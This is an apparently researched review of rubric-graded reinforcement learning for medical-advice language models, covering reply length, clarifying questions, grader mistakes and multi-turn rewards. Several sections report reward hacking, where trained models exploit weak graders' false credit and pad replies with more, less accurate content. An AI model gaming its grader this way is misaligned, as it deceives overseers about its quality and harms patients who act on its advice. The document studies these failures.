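The table does not include GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench scores on 22 September 2026 after finding a misconfiguration in the earlier runs, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Scores quoted from the launch earlier that month are therefore out of date.

These averages don't show how often a model asks clarifying questions. The August version of Sol may average 1,450 characters because it asks a question and stops, or because it gives the same advice in fewer words. Telling these apart would require OpenAI to publish separate results for the criteria about asking questions, along with the lengths of the replies that met them.

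### Which lengths score best

*MDIA* reports scores for one system, a chain of specialised language-model agents that answers clinicians' questions. On HealthBench Professional, the system's replies averaged 0.47 when they were under 2,000 characters, 0.68 between 2,000 and 3,000, and 0.71 between 4,000 and 5,000. Beyond 5,000 characters, the length penalty outweighed the points gained from the extra text.

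The low score for short replies fits the worked example, and *MDIA* attributes it to missing clinical details that are listed in the rubrics. But the figures don't show that shortness itself lowered the scores. The system may have written short replies when it lacked information, for instance because a search failed or the question fell outside its knowledge. It also sometimes produced no answer at all, and later versions replaced these blanks with a brief error message. Such replies would pull down the average for short answers even if good short answers scored well.

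A later change to the same system comes closer to an experiment. The developers told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters by cutting verbosity but never content, and the average reply shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. This reduced the length penalty by 0.047, but the score under GPT-5.4, the main grader, rose only from 0.617 to 0.627, so the shorter replies must have lost about 0.036 in rubric points. Either the system cut some content despite the instruction, or the grader had given some credit for the fuller wording.

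With a second grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score fell from 0.677 to 0.659. (One footnote in *MDIA* describes this change as an increase, but the results tables show a decrease.) Each score has a statistical uncertainty of about 0.02, so neither change is large enough to show whether the shorter replies were better. If one developer had used only the first grader and another only the second, they would still have drawn definite and opposite conclusions.

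Two other changes the developers tried involved replies that leave something open. In the first, they gave the final check to a stronger model. They list this as a failure because the model hedged where the rubrics demanded an explicit recommendation. In the second, the system answered requests that contained little information with a bracketed template and notes to support the decision. A trial on 50 cases suggested a gain of 3.4 percentage points, but the score fell by about 2.5 points on the full set of 525 cases.

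The template results varied widely between specialties. Surgery gained 22 points and rheumatology lost 22, but they had only 17 and 8 cases, so chance could explain much of this. The developers concluded that the system had used the template too broadly, including for questions that called for advice. This seems right, since a template suits a surgeon who wants a form to fill in but not a doctor who wants an opinion. Neither change tested clarifying questions directly, but both produced replies that committed to less and scored lower.

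### Length or coverage

Longer replies could score higher because graders are biased towards long text, or because longer replies contain more of what the rubric lists. The worked example assumes the second explanation. If the first were correct, a better grader might remove much of the disadvantage of replying with a short question.

The best evidence for the second explanation comes from school exams. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers against rubrics. Within a question, longer answers tended to get higher marks, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74 for every grader. On its own, this would look like a bias towards long answers.

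The comparison between the two models, however, suggests that the grader does not reward length itself. Sonnet's answers were about 520 characters long and Luna's about 230, yet their average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. At high reasoning effort, Luna's shorter answers scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's. Lin concludes that length is a proxy for completeness, since answers that cover more of the rubric are usually longer, but that using more words to cover the same points does not raise the score.

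OpenAI's correction is probably compatible with this, even though its models scored higher when they wrote more. A model set to be more verbose probably adds warnings and alternatives, and some of these will earn points in a health rubric. Unlike the answer to an exam question, advice to the parent has no point after which nothing more can earn credit. The model can always add how to store the medicine, how to take a temperature or what to do if the child vomits after a dose, and a physician may have listed any of these in the rubric.

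Lin's result may not fully apply to health advice. No human marked the exam answers, the longest answers were much shorter than a typical chatbot reply, and most questions came with an official answer. In a further test on 12 of the questions, Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept any official answer, and the graders agreed with one another as well as before. When Lin removed the official answers too, agreement between graders fell from 0.888 to 0.628 (where 1 is perfect agreement) and scores rose by 0.074. Health rubrics usually have criteria but no official answer, a combination the test did not include, so length might influence graders more there.

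If coverage is the main reason, a more accurate grader won't help the question-first reply, because the grader is already right to mark it down for leaving out things the physicians listed. A correction for length also can't separate useful words from padding. *MDIA* objects that it may penalise caveats, references and warnings specific to the patient, and proposes that clinicians check how the quality of replies changes with length. In the reply to the parent, for example, the correction would apply the same penalty to a sentence saying that a feverish baby of a few weeks needs to see a doctor now and to an equally long sentence saying that fevers are common and usually pass.

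## What models learn when trained on these criteria

A model can raise its rubric score during training by giving better replies, by exploiting the grader's mistakes, or by covering what the rubric lists while its replies get worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. Researchers call the last two reward hacking, and Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed their experiments to tell them apart.

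The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts with machine-written rubrics. One run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, which is cheap but makes many mistakes, and an otherwise identical run used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same replies against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. Any gap between the training grader's score and the panel's therefore comes from the grading alone.

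### Credit that the panel refused

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the last check. They then calculated how much of that credit the whole panel rejected:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, n_k\, z_k}{\sum_k w_k\, n_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $n_k$ is 1 if the grader credits it now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $z_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If a model gains credit for criteria worth 8, 7 and 5 points and the panel unanimously rejects the one worth 7, the rate is 7/20, or 35%.

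With the weak grader, the rate on medical prompts rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On science prompts, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weak grader and ranged from 19% to 28% with the strong one. The problem persisted in more capable models. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 also started near 39% on medical prompts with the weak grader and ended about 25 points higher.

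The rate probably misses some false credit, because it excludes any that even one panel member accepted. But part of the rate would appear without any learning, since the model writes a new reply at each check and a noisy grader's verdict can change by chance. The rise in the rate under the weak grader is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than the rate itself.

HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, support this reading. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4 to a peak of 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, although its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the strong grader reached 31.9 and stayed close to that score.

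An ordinary accuracy check would have given little warning of the large difference between the graders once training began. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical experts on a separate set of replies that nobody had optimised against the grader. GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 76.3 out of 100 and GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2, about the same as the panel members.

When the researchers also put the rubric in the untrained model's prompt, the panel scored it at 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the rubric. Training with the weak grader never raised the unprompted score above 0.38. So the model could already do most of what the criteria required when told what they were. This may include asking questions and expressing uncertainty, but the scores don't measure those behaviours separately.

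The same idea also prov­ides a way to decide when to stop training. The method compares the probability the model assigns to rubric-guided replies with and without the rubric in its context. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write such replies without being shown the rubric. With the weak graders, it stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, so a developer could detect the problem without paying for a panel.

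### How graders give false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 cases of false credit by the kind of mistake. The examples here are invented.

| Mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts one part of a requirement | 33% | Asks for the child's weight and whether they have had paracetamol today | Asks only for the weight |
| Accepts too few items | 3% | Lists three danger signs | Lists one |
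| Infers something unstated | 18% | Asks for the child's weight | Says that the dose depends on weight |
| Overlooks a missing reason or qualifier | 17% | Says not to give aspirin because of Reye's syndrome | Says only not to give aspirin |
| Accepts a related idea | 8% | Asks for the child's weight | Asks for the child's height |
| Checks only the topic | 21% | Gives the maximum daily dose | Says that too much paracetamol is dangerous |

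The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. A better grader apparently makes the same kinds of mistakes less often, so rubric writers can prepare for them, for instance by splitting a criterion that has two requirements into two criteria.

In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient with a stent asks how often they should have check-ups and whether this depends on the region. One criterion gives points for asking where the patient lives. The reply says that guidelines differ between regions, gives no schedule and asks nothing, yet the grader marks the criterion as met.

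To see how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 replies that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so for 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only generic statements, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Some of the original replies may never have contained the required content, leaving nothing to delete, so the test doesn't give an error rate for ordinary replies. It does show that these graders often award points for something other than what the criterion names.

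Giving a reply credit for a question it didn't ask can remove the incentive to ask. In the earlier example of four replies to the parent, the complete answer scored 28 out of 35 and the answer-and-ask reply scored 35. If the grader mistakes "the dose depends on weight" for a request for the weight, the complete answer gets 7 more points and the two replies tie. Their advantages change from +0.6 and +1.3 to +1.0 each, so the update no longer favours the reply that asks.

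### Better rubric scores, worse replies

A strong grader reduces false credit, but it can only apply the rubric it has. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the three panel models compare replies from the original model with replies from the model trained with the strong grader. They chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when judging without the rubric. They also rated each reply from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

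| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Training with the weak grader lowered the overall rating by about twice as much. The conflict was milder on HealthBench prompts, which have physician-written rubrics. Among 718 prompts where judging with and without the rubric both produced a winner, the judges preferred the trained model on 68% with the rubric and the original model on 57% without it.

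The instructions for judging without the rubric may have exaggerated the conflict. Under them, a reply that listed many items but got several wrong should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. This is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter replies. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, with 1 or 2 minor errors earning a 5 and 5 or more earning a 1, so a longer reply could score lower even if the same share of its claims was wrong. In addition, no doctors or patients compared the replies.

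Longer replies account for much of the change. The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on the medical test prompts and from 2,067 to 3,444 on HealthBench. The HealthBench score rose by 9.6 points over the same period, but OpenAI's correction for length would reduce that gain to about 1.4 points. OpenAI estimated the correction on its own, much stronger models, so the corrected figure is only a rough guide.

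### What the rubrics leave out

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in what rubrics reward. A reply meets a presence-based criterion by including something, and an absence-based criterion by avoiding a fault. Listing facts that a good answer should contain is easy, but nobody can list every way an answer might be wrong, bloated or off the point. In the machine-written rubrics, presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. HealthBench was more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%, partly because it deducts points for faults.

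The next table shows how often replies satisfied each kind of criterion before and after training with the strong grader. A reply satisfies an absence-based criterion by avoiding the fault it describes.

| What the criterion checks | Weight in machine-written rubrics | Satisfied before → after | Weight in HealthBench | Satisfied before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and topics (presence) | 70.6% | 24.1% → 38.5% | 48.9% | 33.9% → 43.0% |
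| Safety disclaimers (presence) | 8.4% | 25.6% → 60.4% | 18.6% | 45.4% → 56.2% |
| Style (presence) | 11.3% | 54.2% → 59.9% | 8.6% | 59.1% → 60.3% |
| Correctness of claims (absence) | 3.6% | 36.2% → 39.1% | 7.8% | 68.5% → 73.2% |
| Things to leave out (absence) | 5.0% | 59.4% → 53.0% | 14.7% | 73.9% → 69.4% |

Almost all the improvement came from presence-based criteria. When the model satisfied more of them on a given prompt, its replies also tended to contain more claims (correlation 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect did not correlate with the number of these criteria satisfied. The model apparently made more mistakes because it said more, which is still a problem for a parent who acts on one of them.

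These are correlations, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, and each configuration had only one training run. Showing that the imbalance causes the decline would require training otherwise identical models on rubrics with different balances. Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from a set of rubrics and found no change in the HealthBench score. But HealthBench also mostly rewards what a response includes, so the score might not have dropped even if responses became less concise or relevant.

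### Stock questions and disclaimers

No category in the table isolates clarifying questions or statements of uncertainty, so the following is an inference. Most criteria for both check only whether the question or statement is present, so training may strengthen habits that loose criteria encourage, such as ending every reply with the same question or disclaimer.

Safety disclaimers provide the closest evidence. These criteria typically ask the reply to recommend consulting a healthcare provider, which doesn't express uncertainty but is just as easy to add to any reply. On the machine-written rubrics, the share of disclaimer criteria that replies met rose by 34.9 percentage points, more than in any other category. On HealthBench it rose by 10.8 points, about as much as for criteria that ask for a list of items.

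For questions, the equivalent would be something like "Does your child have any medical conditions or take other medicines?", which fits nearly any message from a parent. It would meet a loose criterion for asking, and a grader that checks only the topic might accept it in place of a question about the child's weight.

Some HealthBench criteria are meant to prevent this. In an example reproduced in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, a user who takes blood pressure medication asks about interactions with a new herbal supplement. A reply fails a 4-point criterion if it doesn't ask for important context, asks for unimportant context, or contains any factual error. A stock question wouldn't pass this criterion as written. But the criterion combines several requirements, and the most common mistake in the table of grader errors is accepting a reply that meets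 only part of a requirement.

A direct test would use pairs of messages that differ only in whether they state the child's weight. A model that has learned to recognise missing facts would ask for the weight only when it is missing, while one that has learned a stock question would ask both times. To test uncertainty, each pair could consist of an open question and a settled one. The scores reported in the training experiments below can't distinguish the two kinds of learning.

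### Training on one axis at a time

Normally the reward adds up the points from all the criteria, so a few more facts can outweigh a missing clarifying question. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* proposes a method, ARL-RR, that instead trains on one HealthBench axis at a time. Each stage counts only the criteria for one of the five axes: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality.

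Asking for missing facts belongs to context awareness, so it gets a stage in which it doesn't compete with completeness. In the parent's rubric, that stage would count only the 7 points for asking. The question-first and answer-and-ask replies would each have an advantage of +1, and the two replies without a question would each have −1. The question-first reply had −0.7 under the summed reward, and it would do badly again in the completeness stage because it leaves out most of the advice. Only the answer-and-ask reply does well in both stages, so the method should favour that reply if it works as intended.

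The researchers instead argue that separating the axes might help because summing them makes replies harder to tell apart, with strengths on one axis cancelling weaknesses on another. In their measurements, the variance of the reward among replies to the same prompt was 0.10 for the summed reward and 0.20 for context awareness alone. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a smaller spread doesn't by itself weaken the update. If separating the axes helps, it is more likely because it changes which replies score highest.

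ARL-RR improved the overall HealthBench score for all four sizes of Qwen3 tested, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Summed reward | One axis at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Qwen3-32B graded both the training and test replies, so the scores could include credit the trained model had learned to get by exploiting the grader's mistakes. This happened with smaller graders. When the team trained Qwen3-4B with a grader of the same size and a summed reward, that grader gave the final model 0.85, but Qwen3-32B gave it 0.63. Nobody applied the same check to Qwen3-32B's scores.

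The order of the stages also mattered. A version that tried each axis on a sample of the data before choosing the next raised the score of Qwen3-4B from 0.712 to 0.746. Over 15 stages it chose every axis three times, so context awareness received as much training as completeness. But the main results are total scores, which can't show whether the models asked more questions, or whether they still asked the questions learned in one stage after the next.

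### Adapting the rubric during training

Fan and Yoon try to stop false credit in two ways. The grader first gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the reply satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three counts:

$$\rho_k = \min(u_k^{\text{sat}},\, u_k^{\text{cov}},\, u_k^{\text{sup}})$$

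Suppose a grader gives the reply "the dose depends on weight" a satisfaction score of 0.8 for the criterion "asks for the child's weight". If the grader also detects that the reply contains no question, the content score is 0 and the reply gets no reward. Replies also lose reward for being off topic, incoherent or padded, which should discourage some stock caveats.

Between stages of training, a language model looks at recent replies and rewords rubric criteria that are too vague. It might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", for example. A new wording replaces the old one only if it brings the grader into closer agreement with a reference panel and a separate check finds that the meaning hasn't changed. By the end of training, this process had revised 45.2% of the 10,448 HealthBench criteria.

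The method also gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model often fails. It groups criteria by how serious they are and how they depend on the facts in the prompt. Criteria for asking clarifying questions don't have their own group, so a model that rarely asks such questions won't necessarily get a stronger incentive to ask them.

Another part of the reward may discourage clarifying questions. A small reader model uses the reply to answer multiple-choice questions about the facts of the case. A reply that gives a dosing rule helps the reader model answer, but a question to the parent probably doesn't. The training prompts come in pairs with one fact changed, such as an age of 40 or 60, which tests whether the model uses a fact it is given. Leaving the fact out of one version would test whether the model detects that it is missing.

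On HealthBench Hard, the method scored 13.0 with Qwen3-4B, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. It scored 10.3 versus 7.2 with Qwen3-8B, and 15.7 versus 13.1 with Google's small Gemma-e2b. A variant of GRPO without these additions scored 13.3 with Qwen3-4B, slightly more than the full method. Each result comes from one training run. The method's Qwen3-4B score fell by 1.2 points without the checks on content and evidence, and by 3.2 with both the wording and the weights frozen.

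All these scores cover only the accuracy axis, which doesn't measure asking clarifying questions and doesn't score hedging separately from factual correctness. The results therefore don't show whether the method fixes the problem in the stent example.

### Criteria that three models agree on

The rubric itself may contain bad criteria, especially if a language model wrote it. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had three models each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a question and kept only those that all three proposed. Two medical experts, who didn't know where the criteria came from, rated 99.3% of these criteria as clinically relevant, compared with 86.8% and 86.0% for criteria from a single model. The comparison covered only 17 questions.

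Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring all three models to agree can exclude useful criteria. This could easily eliminate useful questions. If only one model proposes asking whether a patient could be pregnant, that criterion is dropped. The models also worked from reference answers where these were available, and a reference answer usually gives information instead of asking for it. Criteria that reward asking questions may therefore be rare in the final set of 5,166 prompts.

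The scoring has clearer consequences for uncertainty. The grader marks each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), whereas ordinary yes-or-no scoring gives 0 for both omissions and errors, which makes any guess worthwhile. With three marks, an error loses as many points as a correct fact gains, so by the earlier calculation the model should state a fact only if it is more than 50% sure. This holds for every criterion, even if nobody predicted the particular mistake. However, the model gains nothing by telling the user that it is unsure, because saying nothing also scores 0.

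Zhu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time to Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In the last step, a model compares pairs of replies when all eight replies to a prompt have the same score.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | Average of six medical tests | Following exact instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 46.0 | 87.3 |
| Criteria from GPT-5 Mini alone | 26.0 | 48.9 | 82.3 |
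| Criteria that three models agree on | 32.7 | 49.3 | 45.3 |
| Plus three-mark scoring | 36.4 | 51.5 | 44.4 |
| Plus comparisons in tied groups | 39.0 | 51.8 | 74.7 |

Yes-or-no scoring produced higher rewards in training than three-mark scoring but worse results on the medical tests. Zhu and colleagues suspect reward hacking, because a longer answer can address more criteria without being penalised for the errors it adds. Their full method also produced the shortest replies of the variants they compared. This is consistent with the Scale AI findings, although Zhu and colleagues penalised errors within each existing criterion rather than adding absence-based criteria.

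In the last column, instruction following recovered by 30 points, even though only 90 tied groups produced a usable comparison. With one training run per variant, some of that recovery may be chance. The HealthBench Hard results are total scores, so they don't show whether a model improved by making fewer confident guesses or merely by adding more correct facts.

### A tree of general criteria

HealthBench's consensus criteria describe behaviour that physicians agree on, so they might seem a safer basis for training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google Research, trained on conversations from HealthBench Consensus, but the reward came from their own system, RubricsTree, which arranges more than 100 yes-or-no criteria in a tree of topics and subtopics. Eight health researchers and engineers and one physician developed the tree after reviewing about 4,000 real user queries. A language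 model selects the branches that apply to each conversation.

A criterion's weight depends on its position in the tree. Each topic divides its weight equally among its subtopics, and each subtopic among its criteria. If a subtopic with a weight of 0.1 contains two criteria, each gets 0.05, but if it contains ten, each gets 0.01. The incentive to ask a question could therefore depend more on how many neighbouring criteria the experts wrote than on how much the missing fact matters.

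Training raised the test scores of Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters by a relative 66.7%, 55.3% and 40.3%, respectively. These are again total scores, although HealthBench Consensus would suit a more detailed report because its criteria include separate groups for seeking context and hedging.

Zhang and colleagues do break down the results of a different experiment, in which they put the tree in a model's prompt or used it to give feedback on a draft. The largest gains on HealthBench Hard were in completeness and context awareness. This experiment involved no training, so it again suggests that models can do more of what rubrics reward when they know the criteria. But a higher score for context awareness doesn't prove that the models asked more questions.

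In one test of the tree itself, Zhang and colleagues removed health data that a question depended on, such as readings from a wearable device, and checked whether the new reply scored lower than the original. It did 67.1% of the time for questions about symptoms and 88.6% of the time for questions about health data. They treat a lower score as a success because they think an evaluator should penalise a reply written without the necessary data. But the best reply without that data might be one that asks the user for it, and the test would count a lower score for that reply as a success too.

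## Rewards that cover a whole conversation

A single-turn score doesn't count the better advice that a clarifying question can lead to, so some developers reward the whole conversation instead. The model asks a question, a simulated user answers, and a grader scores the final advice.

### When asking first is worthwhile

A user may leave without replying, and each extra turn takes time. Let $V_{\text{general}}$ be the value of the best advice the model can give now, $V_{\text{tailored}}$ the value of the advice it could give after a reply, $d$ the chance that the user leaves and $c$ the cost of a turn. Asking first is worthwhile if

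$$(1-d)\,V_{\text{tailored}} - c > V_{\text{general}}$$

Suppose general advice is worth 6, tailored advice is worth 9, and each extra turn subtracts 0.5. If 20% of users leave, asking first is worth $0.8 \times 9 - 0.5 = 6.7$, which is more than 6. If 35% leave, it is worth only 5.35, and the model should give the general advice. The break-even point is about 28%.

This is stricter than the value-of-information test, which counts only the 3 points that the missing fact could add. A user who leaves after a bare question also loses the 6 points of general advice. An answer-and-ask reply prevents that loss, and its value is $(1-d)\,V_{\text{tailored}} + d\,V_{\text{general}} - c$.

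| Chance that the user leaves | General advice only | Question first | Answer-and-ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| 35% | 6.0 | 5.35 | 7.45 |

People who already have usable advice may be less likely to reply. But even if 60% of them left, the answer-and-ask reply would be worth 6.7, the same as a bare question that only 20% of people ignore. The table leaves out the effort of reading a longer message, which matters more for a problem like dizziness, where the general advice is long. If nobody leaves, the question-first and answer-and-ask replies are worth the same, so training a model on users who always reply gives it no extra reward for including advice to use in the meantime.

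In an emergency, such as a fever in a three-week-old baby, $c$ is large and the possible gain is small, so the rule favours giving the urgent advice at once.

### From an exam question to a conversation

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built AskBench, a test that turns exam questions into conversations. A language model takes a question with a known answer, removes or blurs facts that help determine that answer, and lists those facts as a rubric. In one medical example, a mother brings in a young boy with a swollen abdomen. The rubric lists six missing facts: his exact age, his vital signs, how many weeks into the pregnancy he was born, where he comes from, details of the swelling and what he eats.

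The model under test sees only the shortened question. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, acts as both user and grader. It classifies each message from the tested model as a question or a final answer. It replies to questions as the user would, revealing only what the tested model asked for, and checks final answers against the answer to the original question. The tested model has three turns and must answer by the last one.

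The main test set has 100 conversations from each of four datasets, which are the medical exam dataset MedQA and three datasets of maths, science and general reasoning. In a parallel set, the user holds a false belief instead of leaving facts out, and the model has to correct that belief.

For training, Zhao and colleagues turn the same judgements into a reward for each turn.

| What the model does | Reward |
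|---|---|
| Gives a final answer before the last turn | −2 |
| Asks about none of the listed facts | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the listed facts | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of the listed facts in one message | 1 |
| Answers correctly on the last turn | 1 |
| Answers wrongly on the last turn | −1 |
| Still asks a question on the last turn | −2 |

An early answer loses 2 points even if it is correct, while a wrong answer on the last turn loses only 1. Asking about one of the boy's six missing facts earns 0.8, and asking about the other five as well adds only 0.2. The reward also doesn't depend on how many questions a message contains, so a message with 20 questions earns the full point if they cover the six listed facts. ClinicalInquiryBench doesn't penalize extra questions either.

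### What the training changed

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on maths problems and medical exam questions that they had shortened in the same way. They measured how often the final answer was right, how often the model had obtained every listed fact before answering (coverage), and how often it asked another question when it already had them all.

| Measure | MedQA, before | MedQA, after | All four sources, before | All four sources, after |
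|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.8% | 65.0% | 33.2% | 61.5% |
| Coverage | 0.8% | 55.5% | 21.4% | 67.9% |
| Redundant questions | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 3.0% |

Before training, the model almost never obtained all the facts in a medical case, and its accuracy was little better than guessing among the options. After training, it usually obtained them all and asked few redundant questions. Much larger models did fairly well without asking. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct answer in 56.7% of all conversations with a coverage of only 12.4%, so many of the removed facts can't have been essential. Zhao and colleagues checked a sample of 50 and found some cases where they weren't.

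There is reason to be cautious about the medical results. Given the full MedQA questions, the trained model scored 93.6%, up from 65.3%. A second version, trained on the conversations with false beliefs, scored 99.2%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. These scores are hard to believe for a model with 7 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain them. The same grader supplied the training rewards and marked the tests, so the model may have learned to exploit it. However, three different graders agreed on 96 to 98% of final verdicts in a sample of 50 conversations with missing facts, though they didn't check the scores on the full questions.

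Training also made the model ask when nothing was missing. On clearly specified tasks from another dataset, IN3, the original model always responded without asking a question, while the trained model did so 62.5% of the time. The published rates for these tasks are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been only eight tasks.

After training on whole conversations, the model's score on 500 HealthBench conversations rose from 52.6 to 60.6 out of 100, according to Zhao and colleagues' own grader. A version that only imitated example conversations fell to 24.7. Training on whole conversations therefore doesn't have to lower a single-turn score, but the total doesn't show whether the model asked more questions in its HealthBench replies.

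### The penalty for answering early

Exam questions never involve a patient who needs help before the third turn. If the parent of the three-week-old baby wrote to a model trained with this reward, the best first reply would be to take the baby to a doctor now. A grader would probably count that as a final answer and take off 2 points. In a GRPO group where the other replies asked about the baby's temperature or feeding, the update would make the urgent advice less likely.

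The reward for an answer-and-ask reply depends on how the grader classifies it. Suppose the model gives the parent the weight-based rule for paracetamol and asks for the child's weight. The model earns at least 0.8 points if the grader calls this a question and loses 2 if the grader calls it a final answer, a difference of at least 2.8 points for the same reply. Graders are also less consistent before the last turn. In the sample of 50 conversations, pairs of graders agreed exactly on only 60 to 80% of their judgements about which facts the model had asked for.

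A stricter version of AskBench rules out replies that both answer and ask. It allows two turns, and the model's first message must contain only questions or corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in its first message in 387 of 400 conversations where the user held false beliefs, so its accuracy was 1%, even though it corrected all the user's mistakes 73.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues describe this version as a stress test rather than a model of normal conversation. That is fair, but the 1% mostly measures whether the model follows an unusual format.

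If the published formula is taken literally, the penalty applies even when the model has all the facts it needs. A model that gets those facts with its first message would lose 2 points for answering in the second of three turns, and could earn another point by repeating its questions. The model trained on missing facts rarely repeated questions, so the training code may have been more lenient than the formula.

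The version trained on false beliefs did ask too many questions. In medical conversations where the user held a false belief, it asked at least one redundant question 68.8% of the time and answered 56.6% correctly, compared with 73.9% for the version trained on missing facts. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples suggests how this happens. A user who believes that the diabetes drug metformin makes the body release insulin asks why it seldom causes low blood sugar. The model corrects the mistake but then asks whether the user meant metformin, which the user had already named. It could have answered the question in the same message.

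A narrower penalty would be safer for health advice. It could apply only when the model gives advice as if it knew a missing fact, as with the criterion that took off 8 points for stating one dose without knowing the child's weight. The model would then lose no points for urgent warnings or conditional advice.

### Rewarding only the outcome

Developers could avoid classifying each message by rewarding only the final decision and subtracting a small cost for every question. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) gives no separate reward for gathering evidence, which counts only through the diagnosis. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested a similar reward on Google's small medical model MedGemma-4B:

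$$R = U - 0.03\,n$$

Here $U$ is the value of the chosen action for the patient's true condition and $n$ is the number of questions. A decision worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81. Murphy and Saenz wrote the rules that generate the patients, so they could calculate the best possible strategy. In their diagnosis task, that strategy uses 3.9 questions on average.

| Training | Questions per case | Average value | Value for high-risk patients |
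|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.251 | 0.160 |
| Outcome only | 1.8 | 0.285 | 0.098 |
| Outcome plus credit for informative questions | 2.1 | 0.313 | 0.157 |
| Asking and deciding trained separately | 5.0 | 0.304 | 0.158 |

The outcome reward taught the model to ask fewer questions, although it already asked too few. Asking fewer questions reduced the deduction for questions by about 0.02 per case, which is more than half of the improvement in average value. High-risk patients did worse, but only two of the 60 test cases involved such patients, so those figures are only illustrative. Still, the effect has a plausible cause, since every question brings a deduction but may help only in rare cases that add little to the average.

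To counter this, Murphy and Saenz added a credit for each question that made the patient's condition less uncertain:

$$\text{credit} = \lambda\,(H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}})$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model could know the condition for sure, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the credit. If a patient is equally likely to be seriously ill or not, $H$ is 0.69. An answer that raises the probability of serious illness to 90% lowers $H$ to 0.33. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the credit for the question is 0.07, which is more than the 0.03 penalty for asking it.

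The credit helped most with the 35 moderate-risk patients. With it, the model found a nearly optimal course in at least one of 12 attempts for 67% of them, compared with 38% under the outcome reward, averaged over three training runs.

Less uncertainty doesn't always mean better advice, however. Suppose a second question raises the probability of serious illness from 90% to 99%, but the patient should go to hospital either way. The answer doesn't affect the decision, yet with $\lambda = 0.2$ the question earns a reward of 0.054, more than the 0.03 penalty for asking it. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the reward is 0.027, which is less than the penalty. The results for choosing a dose of a drug that prevents blood clots fit this pattern. The best strategy for that task asks 2.8 questions on average, while the model asked 1.2 with $\lambda = 0.03$, 2.7 with 0.1 and 4.1 with 0.2. Even when it asked 2.7,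 its average result was no better than the untrained model's, because the best strategy for this task is only slightly better than choosing the same action for everybody.

### Giving credit to particular questions

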